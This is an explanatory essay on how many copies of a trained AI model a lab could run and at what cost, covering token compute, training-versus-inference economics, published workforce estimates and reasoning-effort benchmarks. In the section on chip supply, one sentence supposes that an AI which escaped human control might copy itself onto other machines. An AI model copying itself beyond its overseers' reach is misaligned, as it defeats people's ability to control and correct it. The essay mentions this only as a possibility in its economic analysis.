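# Costly reasoning and the economics of copying trained AI workers

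## Training a model, running it, and copying it

Companies train a large AI model once and then run it as often as customers will pay for. Training takes months on tens of thousands of specialised chips, and afterwards the same chips can run many copies of the model at once. If a laboratory trained a model that could do the job of a software engineer or a tax accountant, how many such workers would be available the next day, and what would an hour of their work cost?

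Forecasts of AI takeoff depend heavily on how much it costs to run each copy of a trained model. Takeoff is the passage from AI at roughly human level to AI that transforms the economy or far exceeds people, and it counts as fast if it takes months or a few years. Many arguments for a fast takeoff assume that hundreds of thousands or millions of copies could start work at once, each for far less than a salary. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, described two cases in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit. If human-level work costs 10 cents an hour when the model comes out, companies will try to use it for all kinds of jobs. If it costs $10,000 an hour, the release might change very little at first. Which case is closer to the truth depends on how much computation the model needs each time someone uses it.

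### Tokens, parameters and the cost of a word

A language model reads and writes text in small units called tokens. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, an English token averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, so a 750-word memo is about 1,000 tokens. The model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, whose values are set during training. Running the model is called inference. According to *Minions* (2025), the chips process the whole prompt in one pass through the weights, then make another pass for each new output token.

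A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and chip makers state a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues used this rule in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), their study of how models improve with size, and engineers still use it.

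Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters to process each token, and only those active parameters count toward the computation. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its DeepSeek-V4-Pro model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which about 49 billion are active at a time. Most of the parameters are divided among "experts", blocks of weights of which only a few process each token. At two FLOP per active parameter, a token takes about 98 billion FLOP, and a 1,000-token memo about 98 trillion. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a peak rate of roughly 1,000 trillion FLOP/s, so the memo would take about a tenth of a second of one chip's time at full speed, which chips rarely reach in practice.

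The rule leaves out a cost that grows with the length of the text. To produce a token, the model also compares it with the tokens before it, a step called attention. The fuller formula in Kaplan and colleagues is:

FLOP per token ≈ 2N + 2 × L × n × d

Here N is the number of parameters, L the number of layers, n the number of tokens in the context (the text the model is processing), and d the model's width, which is how many numbers represent each token. Kaplan and colleagues worked with contexts of 1,024 tokens, so they could ignore the second term. In a model of the standard shape they assumed, the two terms become equal when the context reaches twelve times the width. At DeepSeek-V4-Pro's width of 7,168, that would happen at about 86,000 tokens, which long reasoning can exceed. DeepSeek redesigned attention for this reason, and *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the new model uses 27% of the per-token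 FLOP of its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, at a context of one million tokens. The 2-FLOP rule is a good estimate for short texts but only a lower bound for very long ones.

### What a lab pays once and what it pays every time

Training compute is the computation a developer uses once to make a model. For each token of training text, the chips run the model forward, then run a backward pass to work out how to adjust the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so the total is about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, so this main stage of training, called pre-training, took roughly 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 10^25 FLOP. Post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions and to reason, takes additional compute.

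Inference compute is the compute a model uses each time it runs. Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token and generation takes 2, so the compute used for a pre-training run could generate three times as many tokens as the model trained on. For V4-Pro, that would be about 99 trillion tokens, or 99 billion memos of 1,000 tokens each.

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), Ord compares the compute used to pre-train a model with the compute used to deploy it. Using round numbers for a model of the GPT-4 generation, with 10 trillion training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer, he finds that deployment overtakes pre-training after 10 billion answers. His formula leaves out the constants 6 (for training) and 2 (for inference), which raise the figure to 30 billion. He adds that commercial frontier systems usually seem to pass this point. If each answer took 100,000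 tokens of reasoning instead of 1,000, deployment would overtake pre-training after only 300 million answers.

A lab that improves a model with more training pays for the improvement once, plus a smaller recurring charge if the new model is larger. If the same improvement comes from more inference, someone pays for it again on every task. Ord compared this to the difference between a stock and a flow.

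Customers see the recurring cost as a price per million tokens. When DeepSeek-V4 came out, The Decoder listed prices per million output tokens of $3.48 for V4-Pro, $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Input tokens were cheaper, at $1.74 for V4-Pro and $5 for each of the other two. OpenAI warns that a model with a lower token price can still cost more on a given task, because models differ in how much text and reasoning they generate.

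### The model, the instance and the worker-equivalent

The word "copy" can refer to a file, a running process or a worker, and the three have very different costs.

A trained model is stored as a file of weights. DeepSeek stores the experts, which make up nearly all of V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters, at half a byte per parameter, so the file is just under a terabyte and fits on an ordinary hard drive. Copying it costs almost nothing, but to run the model, an operator has to load all the weights into the fast memory of AI chips, including those that sit idle for most tokens, because the next token may use them. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of that memory, so V4-Pro would fill more than ten. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, estimates that it typically takes tens of thousands of chips to train a frontier model and a few dozen to run it. It calls this property "train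 once, deploy many".

An instance is one running copy of the model, a single stream of reading and writing with its own context and task. Engineers often use the word for the group of chips that holds the weights, as Erdil (2025) does in *Inference economics of language models*, but one such group can serve many streams at once. When the chips generate a token for a single user, they spend most of their time fetching weights from memory. They can then apply the same weights to other users' tokens in little extra time. According to *Minions*, for most models and hardware, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck only at more than 100 simultaneous requests. A few dozen chips may therefore carry a hundred instances or more, so dividing the world's chips by a few dozen gives too low a count. For a large operator, a better first estimate is total FLOP/s divided by the FLOP/s that each stream uses. This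 is still too high for long contexts, since every stream also needs memory for its own text.

Operators can also run fewer streams at higher speed. Spreading one model over more chips makes each stream faster, up to the point where communication between the chips cancels the gain. In a simplified version of Erdil's model, with unlimited bandwidth between chips, the fastest possible stream uses about three times as much chip time per token as the most efficient one.

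A worker-equivalent is the amount of running AI that does the work of one full-time human professional, which can be more or less than one instance. An instance that worked at human speed and never stopped would amount to about four worker-equivalents, because a week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes about 40 of them. If the model needed ten simultaneous attempts to match the professional's quality, it would take ten instances to produce that same output, and each would amount to less than half a worker-equivalent. Converting a number of instances into a number of workers therefore requires assumptions about speed and quality.

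Even then, a million worker-equivalents may not produce a million times as much as one. Epoch AI assumes in its growth model that doubling the number of copies doubles output, but lists this among the model's unrealistic assumptions.

### Spending more on a single task

Ord compares the two kinds of compute to stages of a person's career. Training is like their education, which gives them more knowledge before they start work, and inference is like the time they then spend on the job. A model that answers at once is like an employee who has to dictate a client's report in one go. With ten times the inference, the model can draft, criticise and rearrange its answer before handing it over, as an employee could with 100 minutes instead of 10. Using more inference to get better results is called inference scaling.

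The most familiar form of costly reasoning is a longer chain of thought. Developers train a reasoning model to write out intermediate steps before it replies, mostly by rewarding it for correct final answers. Users often see only the reply, but OpenAI still bills the hidden reasoning tokens as output.

Many reasoning models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason. DeepSeek produced three effort levels by training with different penalties for length and different limits on context. In its tests of knowledge and reasoning, it gave V4-Pro a context of 8,000 tokens with reasoning switched off, 128,000 at the "High" setting and 384,000 at "Max". *DeepSeek-V4* reports respective scores of 0.4%, 27.4% and 38.3% on Apex, a set of very hard mathematics problems. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, the scores are 82.9%, 87.1% and 87.5%. The context limits don't show how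 many tokens the model used, but they give an idea of the range. All three settings use the same model, so the cost of pre-training is the same.

A second method is to make many attempts in parallel and select the best. This requires a way to recognise a good answer, such as a test suite or a proof checker. For the hardest mathematics, DeepSeek had its system generate candidate proofs in ordinary language, filter them by checking its own work, and pass the remaining ones to an agent that wrote formal proofs for a computer program to verify. DeepSeek reports that this pipeline scored 120 out of 120 on the 2025 Putnam, a university mathematics competition. Running attempts in parallel means the wait need not grow much, but the compute grows with the number of attempts. Discarded attempts also cost money, so a customer who requests the best of three candidates through OpenAI's older interface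 may pay for three times the tokens.

Long agent runs also require a lot of computation. An agent is a model that uses tools to do things like run a program or search the web, then reads the result and decides on the next step. DeepSeek allowed up to 500 steps and 512,000 tokens of context in its software tests. Each step adds text that later steps have to take into account, so the attention computation for each new token increases as the run goes on. Operators can store the results of earlier computation to avoid reprocessing the whole history at every step.

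Compute use multiplies when a model makes more attempts at a task and also reasons for longer in each one. Ten attempts, each with a chain of thought ten times as long, take at least a hundred times the compute of one short attempt. The chips doing this work cannot be used for other tasks, so they can supply fewer worker-equivalents.

### Time horizon

Whether a model "can do a professional's job" is harder to measure than its FLOP. The most widely used measure is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts that an AI agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. A 50% horizon of two hours means that the agent should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The horizon does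 not measure how long the agent itself runs, which may be minutes or all night, or what the run costs.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. It found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that a jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The kind of task matters even more. METR (2026) put horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times below those for software.

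METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. The title of its November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. One new task was to design evaluations for METR's own researchers, who judged none of the AI-written designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that real work is messier than benchmark tasks and that the horizons on it are far shorter. If he is right, each copy of a model with a benchmark horizon of a full working day is still some way short of one worker-equivalent, however many copies the chips can run.

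## The argument that trained AI workers can be copied cheaply by the million

Suppose that a laboratory closed the gap between benchmark tasks and real jobs, and trained a model that could do whatever a skilled professional does at a computer. The copying argument is about what the laboratory could do next with the chips it had used for training. It has five premises:

1. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one instance of it.
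2. When training ends, the laboratory can switch the training chips to running the model.
3. Each instance does work of professional quality while producing tokens at an ordinary rate, roughly as fast as a person reads, speaks or thinks in words.
4. An hour of this work costs less than a professional's hourly wage.
5. The work divides well among a very large number of instances.

If all five hold, a lab gets a huge AI workforce within weeks of finishing training. A country needs about twenty years to raise and educate a new worker, but the lab would get all of its workers at once, each with the same skills as the first. *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, on Cotra and Piper's blog Planned Obsolescence, says that a lab whose AI can fully replace its employees would increase its workforce by a factor of 100,000. According to the post, those AIs could develop vastly superhuman systems in under a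 year if they did AI research.

### From a training run to a number of workers

The basic formula is a division:

worker-equivalents = available FLOP/s ÷ FLOP/s per worker-equivalent

The FLOP/s per worker-equivalent is the computation needed for one token, multiplied by the number of tokens that one worker produces each second.

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, did this calculation for GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI had not published the figures he needed, so he started from an estimate of 3 × 10^25 FLOP for the training run and assumed it took 115 days, or about 10 million seconds. The cluster must therefore have delivered about 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

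Davidson estimated the model's size using Chinchilla scaling, a rule of thumb named after a DeepMind model. The rule is that, for a fixed amount of training compute, a developer gets the best results with about 20 training tokens per parameter. Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so 3 × 10^25 FLOP is enough to train a model with about 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter, or 10^12 FLOP, so the cluster could produce 3 million tokens a second. Davidson counted 10 tokens a second as the output of one person, which he considered a generous allowance for everything someone writes, says and thinks, so the cluster's output would equal that of 300,000 workers.

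He gave the same number in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Tom Davidson on How Quickly AI Could Automate the Economy*, but there he spoke of ten words a second. Ten words are about 13 tokens, which would reduce the count to 225,000. Other corrections would raise it. According to unofficial reports, GPT-4 has 1.76 trillion parameters, of which perhaps a tenth are active for each token. If those reports are right, a token takes about 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP and the cluster could support some 860,000 workers. The instances could also work nights and weekends, which would multiply any of these worker counts by about four.

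The calculation strongly supports the first premise. Running one such worker continuously for a year would take about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used in the training run. Even if Davidson's inputs were wrong by a factor of ten, training would still take far more compute than running a single instance.

### Why a larger training run gives more workers

Davidson expected each new generation of models to support more copies, even though larger models cost more to run. He assumed for simplicity that GPT-5 would have ten times as many parameters and ten times as much training data as GPT-4, and that GPT-6 would scale up both tenfold again. In the interview he estimated that 3 million copies of GPT-5 could run in parallel, and 30 million copies of GPT-6.

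A little algebra explains the pattern. Let N be the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, T the length of the training run in seconds, and r the number of tokens a second that one worker produces. The cluster delivers 6 × N × D ÷ T FLOP/s, and one worker uses 2 × N × r. When we divide the first by the second, N cancels:

worker-equivalents = 3D ÷ (r × T)

The number of AI workers a training cluster can run depends on the amount of training data and not on the size of the model, because a larger model raises the compute needed for training and for running by the same factor. With ten times the parameters and ten times the data, training takes a hundred times the compute, so a lab that wants to finish in the same number of days needs a hundred times the chips. Each token takes only ten times as much compute to generate, so the cluster can run ten times as many workers.

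DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a more recent example. If its training on 33 trillion tokens had taken 100 days, the same chips could run about 1.1 million AI workers, each generating 10 tokens a second. That is almost four times Davidson's figure for GPT-4, with a third of the training compute. DeepSeek used about 670 training tokens per active parameter instead of 20, so its model is smaller and needs less compute to run.

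Two things could limit the number of workers as training runs grow. If developers run short of useful data, they may put the extra compute into more parameters, which doesn't increase D. Developers may also train for longer. A researcher at Epoch AI, commenting in *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, reported that training runs had lengthened by about 30% a year over a decade and that recent large ones often took up to 90 days. If that trend continued, runs would last nine months by the end of the decade. A lab that spreads the same computation over three times as many days needs only a third of the chips, so it has a third as many workers when it finishes.

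### How the best-known estimates differ

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes in 2022, Holden Karnofsky reached a much larger number without counting tokens. He relied on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the computing needs of human-level AI partly by comparison with the brain. In a footnote, he assumes that training takes 10^30 FLOP and that one human-level AI runs on 10^14 FLOP/s. Dividing the first by the second gives 10^16 seconds of work, or about 300 million years. With as much computation as it used for training, the developer could therefore run several hundred million copies for a year each. Karnofsky compares this with 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

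Both inputs are debatable. The compute needed to run each copy is a tenth of the report's central estimate, and the training compute is about ten times what the report expected to be available in 2036, the year Karnofsky uses in his example. He says the central assumptions would give an even larger number, because under them human-level AI arrives later and takes more compute to train. His figure also spreads the training compute over a whole year. If the training run had taken 90 days, the cluster that did it could run about 1.3 billion copies at once.

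In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expected many millions of copies of AI workers, perhaps equal to 100 million humans and soon running at more than ten times human speed. His main assumption was that the price of a token from the best model stays roughly flat as models improve. He pointed out that GPT-4 cost less to use in 2024 than GPT-3 had at its release. He also argued that more efficient algorithms could offset the cost of running larger models. For example, if better algorithms and more hardware each make training a hundred times more effective, the combined gain is 10,000. Under Chinchilla scaling, the model's size and running cost would grow with the square root of that gain, or a hundredfold. If the better algorithms also make the model a hundred times cheaper to run, the two effects cancel. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that improvements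 in training efficiency often, but not always, carry over to inference.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a developer could use the resources that trained a model to run millions of instances of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He called this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He based the number of instances on the clusters he expected around 2027, and the speed on the models of the day, which could write a page in about 20 seconds. He repeated the passage in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) and asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He also warned that the physical world, or the software the models work with, might respond too slowly for them to run at full speed.

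It is easy to count speed twice here. A cluster that produces 3 million tokens a second can run 300,000 instances at 10 tokens a second or 60,000 instances at 50. At 50, each instance does the work of five people, but the total is still equivalent to 300,000 workers. Millions of instances at 100 times human speed amount to hundreds of millions of workers only if the cluster can generate enough tokens to run them all at that speed.

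To see how much depends on the running cost, we can hold the training run constant. Epoch AI has estimated that a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030. Over 100 days, it would need a cluster delivering 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s. With a worker at 10 tokens a second wherever the calculation uses tokens, four assumptions about the cost of running the model give these counts:

| Assumption | Worker-equivalents |
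|---|---|
| Only parameters grow, and training data stay at GPT-3's 300 billion tokens | about 10,000 |
| One worker needs 10^15 FLOP/s, a common estimate for the human brain | about 23 million |
| Parameters and data grow together, at 20 tokens per parameter | about 28 million |
| A token costs the same 10^12 FLOP as in Davidson's GPT-4 example | about 2.3 billion |

The lowest figure is a limiting case, since labs already train on far more data than OpenAI used for GPT-3. The highest uses Aschenbrenner's assumption, but applies it to computation instead of price. The third row needs more than 800 trillion training tokens, about 25 times what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, so a shortage of data could lower that number. The brain figure comes from Joe Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He judged that 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to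 be enough, given the right software, but that this software might be very hard to create.

Counting chips gives a similar result to the two middle rows. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, estimated that one H100 could produce about 256 tokens a second with GPT-4, after allowing for the time chips spend waiting for data from memory. With a model that has a hundred times the parameters, the same chip might produce about 2.6 tokens a second. A company with 100 million such chips could then generate about 260 million tokens a second, enough for 26 million workers. The agreement is only partly reassuring, because the chip count and the third row both depend on the assumptions that the model is about a hundred times larger than GPT-4 and that a worker needs 10 tokens a second.

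### How many tokens a second make a worker

Nobody derived the figure of 10 tokens a second from a study of professionals at work. Other ways of turning a person into a token rate give different numbers of workers for the same cluster. For Davidson's 3 million tokens a second, they are:

| Human benchmark | Tokens per second | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Ten words a second, as in Davidson's interview | 13.3 | 225,000 |
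| Ten tokens a second, as in his calculation | 10 | 300,000 |
| Reading at 238 words a minute | 5.3 | 570,000 |
| Inner monologue at 100 tokens a minute (Aschenbrenner) | 1.7 | 1.8 million |
| Typing at 52 words a minute | 1.2 | 2.6 million |

The choice of benchmark changes the result by a factor of about twelve. All five benchmarks measure how fast a person processes or produces words. An engineer who spends a morning finding a fault and then changes one line has typed almost nothing, and much of her thinking may not have been in words. We can't use her rate of speech or typing to estimate how many tokens a model would need to find the same fault.

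### Switching the chips over

The second premise is true in a physical sense, and operators can also run models on older chips. But the 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s in Davidson's example is the cluster's speed during training. The cluster is likely to deliver less useful computation once it switches to generating text, because memory limits the speed of that work.

The laboratory would probably also want the chips to begin training its next model, and it may need some to serve customers. Epoch AI found that a lab does best by splitting its compute about equally between training and inference, and that OpenAI's actual split appeared to be close to this. With an equal split, a lab's inference chips can run about as many workers as its training cluster could, while training continues. If the lab stops training, it can run about twice as many.

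### One company's chips or the world's

All of these estimates start from the computing power used to train the model, but most of the world's computing power may be the more relevant amount. Cold Takes treats the several hundred million copies as a starting point, because AI workers could earn money to buy or rent more hardware and could soon number in the billions.

Competition between AI companies would not necessarily prevent this. A company whose model can do any remote job could earn more per rented chip than a cloud provider's other customers, so it could outbid them. If two companies had such models, they would bid against each other, and the chips would run AI workers whichever company won. The model could also spread without its developer's consent. Someone might steal or publish the weights, or an AI that had escaped human control might copy itself onto other machines. Rivals might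 build an equivalent model within months. In any of these cases, the training cluster would determine the size of the workforce only for a short time.

This period could last a while, for several reasons. Cloud providers have already committed capacity to other customers under long contracts. A company needs capital before it can outbid everyone else, and its revenue depends on how fast its customers decide to buy. A government that controlled the model might run it only on servers it owned. A government could also halt AI development at about human level, although a ban on training new models would not by itself stop anyone from running an existing one on more chips.

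The training cluster is therefore a reasonable basis for estimating the number of copies in the first weeks or months, and the world's chips become more relevant after that. The early period matters most if the company immediately puts its copies to work on AI research, because they could then change the technology before the company has rented any chips. The bidding argument also depends on the fourth premise. A company can outbid other users only if an hour of chip time is worth more running AI workers than doing something else. If each worker needs a hundred times as many chips, the company earns a hundredth as much from each chip and may be outbid.

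### Finding work for a hundred million newcomers

The United States had about 135 million full-time workers in 2024. An AI workforce of 300 million would be more than twice as large, and firms probably could not absorb it within a year. To use an AI accountant, a firm has to decide which tasks to hand over, give the model access to records and software, check its work and settle who is responsible for mistakes. If customers don't want the additional output, the extra instances will sit idle or the price of their work will fall.

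Aschenbrenner thought that adoption could be fast. He expected a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that is onboarded like a new employee and uses the same software as its colleagues. Earlier models require firms to reorganise their work around them, so he thought many firms might wait for the drop-in version, and economic value could then rise suddenly. Drop-in workers would reduce the cost of adding each worker, and AI managers might take over some of the supervision. Firms would still need customers and someone to take legal responsibility, and a firm that has never had more than a thousand employees would have to learn how to use a million.

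The objection is weaker if a lab employs the copies itself. Somewhere between thousands and tens of thousands of people work on advancing the frontier of AI, so even Davidson's 300,000 copies would be many times the existing research workforce. The lab could put them to work without waiting for customers.

It would then run into the limits of the fifth premise. A million tax returns can easily be divided among a million instances, but in AI research the result of one experiment often determines what to try next. Experiments also need chips, and a chip that is running an AI researcher can't run the experiment the researcher has proposed. Amodei expects the copies to be able to work separately on unrelated tasks or together like human colleagues, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular jobs. Even with good organisation, a project takes at least as long as its longest sequence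 of dependent steps.

Such a chain can be sped up by running faster copies, but not by adding more of them. Speed is also limited, because a model has to finish each token before it can start the next. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates that a large model needs about 20 milliseconds per token, which works out to 50 tokens or about 37 words a second, roughly nine times as fast as an average person reads. Serving many requests at once raises the cluster's total output but doesn't speed up any one line of thought.

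These difficulties would slow the effects of a large AI workforce, and they give reason to doubt that a million copies would do the work of a million people. But the copies would still exist and still be cheap. A lab with 30 million AI workers could leave 90% of them idle and still have a larger workforce than any company in the world.

### Human-grade work at an ordinary token rate

Inference scaling threatens the argument's third premise. The copy-count formula treats a stream of 10 tokens a second as one professional. If a model must produce 1,000 tokens a second to match a professional, through longer reasoning or many parallel attempts, every estimate that used 10 is too high by a factor of 100.

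The fourth premise would weaken at the same time. At 10 tokens a second, a model produces 36,000 tokens in an hour. That costs about $1.08 at GPT-5.5's price of $30 per million output tokens, and about 13 cents at DeepSeek-V4-Pro's price, before any charge for the text that the model reads. Both amounts are far below a professional's hourly wage, but they cover an hour of professional work only if 36,000 tokens are enough to do it.

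A lab can generate enough tokens for a large workforce before its models can do the work. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated in 2023 that ChatGPT had 13 million daily users, who each sent about 15 queries a day and received about 2,000 tokens per answer. That comes to 4.5 million tokens a second. By Davidson's measure, OpenAI was running the equivalent of 450,000 workers, but it had not added 450,000 professionals to the economy, because its models could not yet do most of a professional's job.

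The third premise can hold even when models reason at length. Aschenbrenner expected models to improve by thinking for longer, and he compared the number of tokens they might use with the time a person would spend on the same problem. Tens of thousands of tokens corresponded to half a working day, hundreds of thousands to a week and millions to several months. The token rate stays ordinary because the number of tokens grows in proportion to the human time. A model that writes 240,000 tokens to complete a 40-hour project works at Aschenbrenner's 100 tokens a minute. If the model needs 24 million tokens for that project, the premise fails because each hour of human work takes a hundred times the computation.

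In his longer report on takeoff, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Davidson considered that a lab might first use AI to perform every task by spending a huge amount of computation each time the model runs. He wrote in a footnote that the lab's AI workforce would be smaller than its human one at that stage.

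## Whether the best performance needs long reasoning on every task

How much of the AI workforce would be lost to long reasoning depends on which work needs it. It is easy to confuse three claims about this:

1. Every task needs long reasoning. A model that reasons briefly does clearly worse even at routine work, so the whole workforce shrinks.
2. Only the hardest tasks need it. A model can answer a customer's letter almost at once, and has to think for hours only about something like a mathematical proof.
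3. A capability needs long reasoning only when it first appears. Later models get the same result with far fewer tokens, so the shortage of workers is temporary.

To test whether the best performance needs long reasoning on every task, we can run one model at low and high effort on ordinary work and see whether the score falls sharply at low effort. If only the hardest tasks need long reasoning, the gap should be small on easy tasks and grow with difficulty. Another possibility is that a capability needs long reasoning only when it first appears. To test that, we can fix a score and count the tokens that successive models need to reach it. The last two claims can both be true, because the hardest tasks of one year may be fairly easy for the next year's models.

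### Where the gains of reasoning models came from

Developers train reasoning models mainly with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. This can raise scores by improving the model's reasoning at a given length or by teaching it to make good use of a much longer chain of thought.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord tried to separate the benefit of reasoning training from the benefit of longer reasoning. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.6, an ordinary model, with Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from it. The reasoning model did somewhat better at the same number of tokens, but it could also use chains of thought about 30 times longer, and the extra length contributed much more to its score. Ord estimated that reinforcement learning for this first round of models cost around 1% as much as pre-training. Getting the best score,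 however, meant paying for about 30 times as much inference on every question.

He then estimated how much reinforcement learning it takes to match a given increase in inference. When OpenAI launched o1, its first reasoning model, it published results on AIME, a mathematics contest for American secondary-school students. According to Ord, 100 times more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, it would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match 100 times more inference. His rule can be written as:

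equivalent increase in inference ≈ √(increase in reinforcement-learning compute)

Using ten times as much reinforcement learning therefore improves performance about as much as using three times as many reasoning tokens. Ord found the same ratio when he compared o1 with its successor o3, and o3 with GPT-5.

Labs could accept this low return on compute at first because reinforcement learning used so little of it. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase between o1 and o3 might have raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute. This changes once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, which xAI suggested was already the case for its Grok 4 model in July 2025. The next tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pre-training compute, so training uses 5.5 times as much compute as before. Ord concluded that more inference was the only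 form of compute scaling left.

The main reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), found Ord's framing useful but advised treating the 10,000-fold figure cautiously, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of its chart and Ord had read the slopes from a small number of points. Training recipes have also probably improved since o1 and o3. Epoch AI cited an experiment in which one reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of another, though at a much smaller scale. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the November version of Ord's essay, partly answers the objection about the axes, since it reproduces a copy of the chart on which OpenAI had marked the relative amounts of compute.

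The point about recipes is more serious because Ord's whole estimate depends on the slope for reinforcement learning being half as steep as the slope for inference. If a new recipe doubled the slope for reinforcement learning, multiplying its compute by a given factor would help as much as multiplying inference compute by the same factor. The estimate describes the methods of 2024 and 2025, and nobody outside the labs knows how well it fits the models of 2026.

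Ord and Epoch AI agree that reinforcement learning helps largely because it lets models use longer outputs. This doesn't establish that the best performance needs long reasoning on every task. AIME problems are hard, and we can't infer from a result on them how long a model has to think about an easier task, such as an expense report.

Ord's own comparisons also favour the first-appearance claim. If o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 for the same score, and GPT-5 about a third as many as o3, then two generations of models cut the required reasoning by a factor of nine. This figure is rough because the two comparisons use different benchmarks. Epoch AI found a similar drop on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens at high effort to solve 27% of them, and in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million at low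 effort.

### One model at several effort levels

The non-profit ARC Prize publishes the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which test whether a system can work out rules it has never seen. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of puzzles on coloured grids. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal by making moves.

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at both the "High" and the "Max" effort setting. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it scored 88.3% at High and 90.4% at Max. Those scores come from puzzles that ARC Prize keeps from the public, but it also lists the result for each public puzzle. Of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, Opus 5 solved 106 at both settings, eight only at Max, and three only at High, and it failed three at both. The extra reasoning thus changed the result on only about one puzzle in ten,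 and some of those changes are probably luck, since more reasoning shouldn't make a puzzle harder.

High is already a demanding effort setting, so the Opus 5 results show only that the last increase in effort improved performance little. DeepSeek's tests of V4-Pro included a setting with no reasoning. In those tests, reasoning added little on MMLU-Pro but accounted for nearly the whole score on the very hard Apex problems. We would expect this pattern if only the hardest tasks need long reasoning.

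Tests closer to paid work also show small gaps between effort levels. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, its largest GPT-5.6 model, scored 53.6 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional workflows in 55 fields, and only 1.7 points lower at medium effort. xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 42 at low effort and 46 at high effort on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages tests of reasoning, coding and tool use.

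Four points is a modest but not trivial difference. GPT-5.6 Sol led the smaller Terra by the same margin on an earlier version of the index, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Terra cost half as much per task. A four-point gap in the average could also come from a large loss on a few hard tests and equal scores on the rest. Still, if every task needed long reasoning, a model at low effort should lose much more than four points.

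ARC-AGI-3 is a much more expensive test. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-5.6 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* puts the cost of the full evaluation at maximum effort close to $20,000. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* lists 55 games in the non-public set, so each game cost about $360. On the Artificial Analysis index, Sol cost $1.04 per task, also at maximum effort. The same model at the same setting therefore cost about 350 times as much per game as per index task, though a game is a much longer task than most of those in the index.

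Eight weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the same test for $26,000. Spending more on GPT-5.6 would hardly have closed that gap. Astra's results are the most detailed published for a single model, because ARC Prize ran it at six effort levels with two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it grows too long. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the costs per game are its totals divided by 55.

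| Effort level | Standard: score | Standard: cost per game | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $470 | 98.6% | $320 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $680 | 98.4% | $330 |
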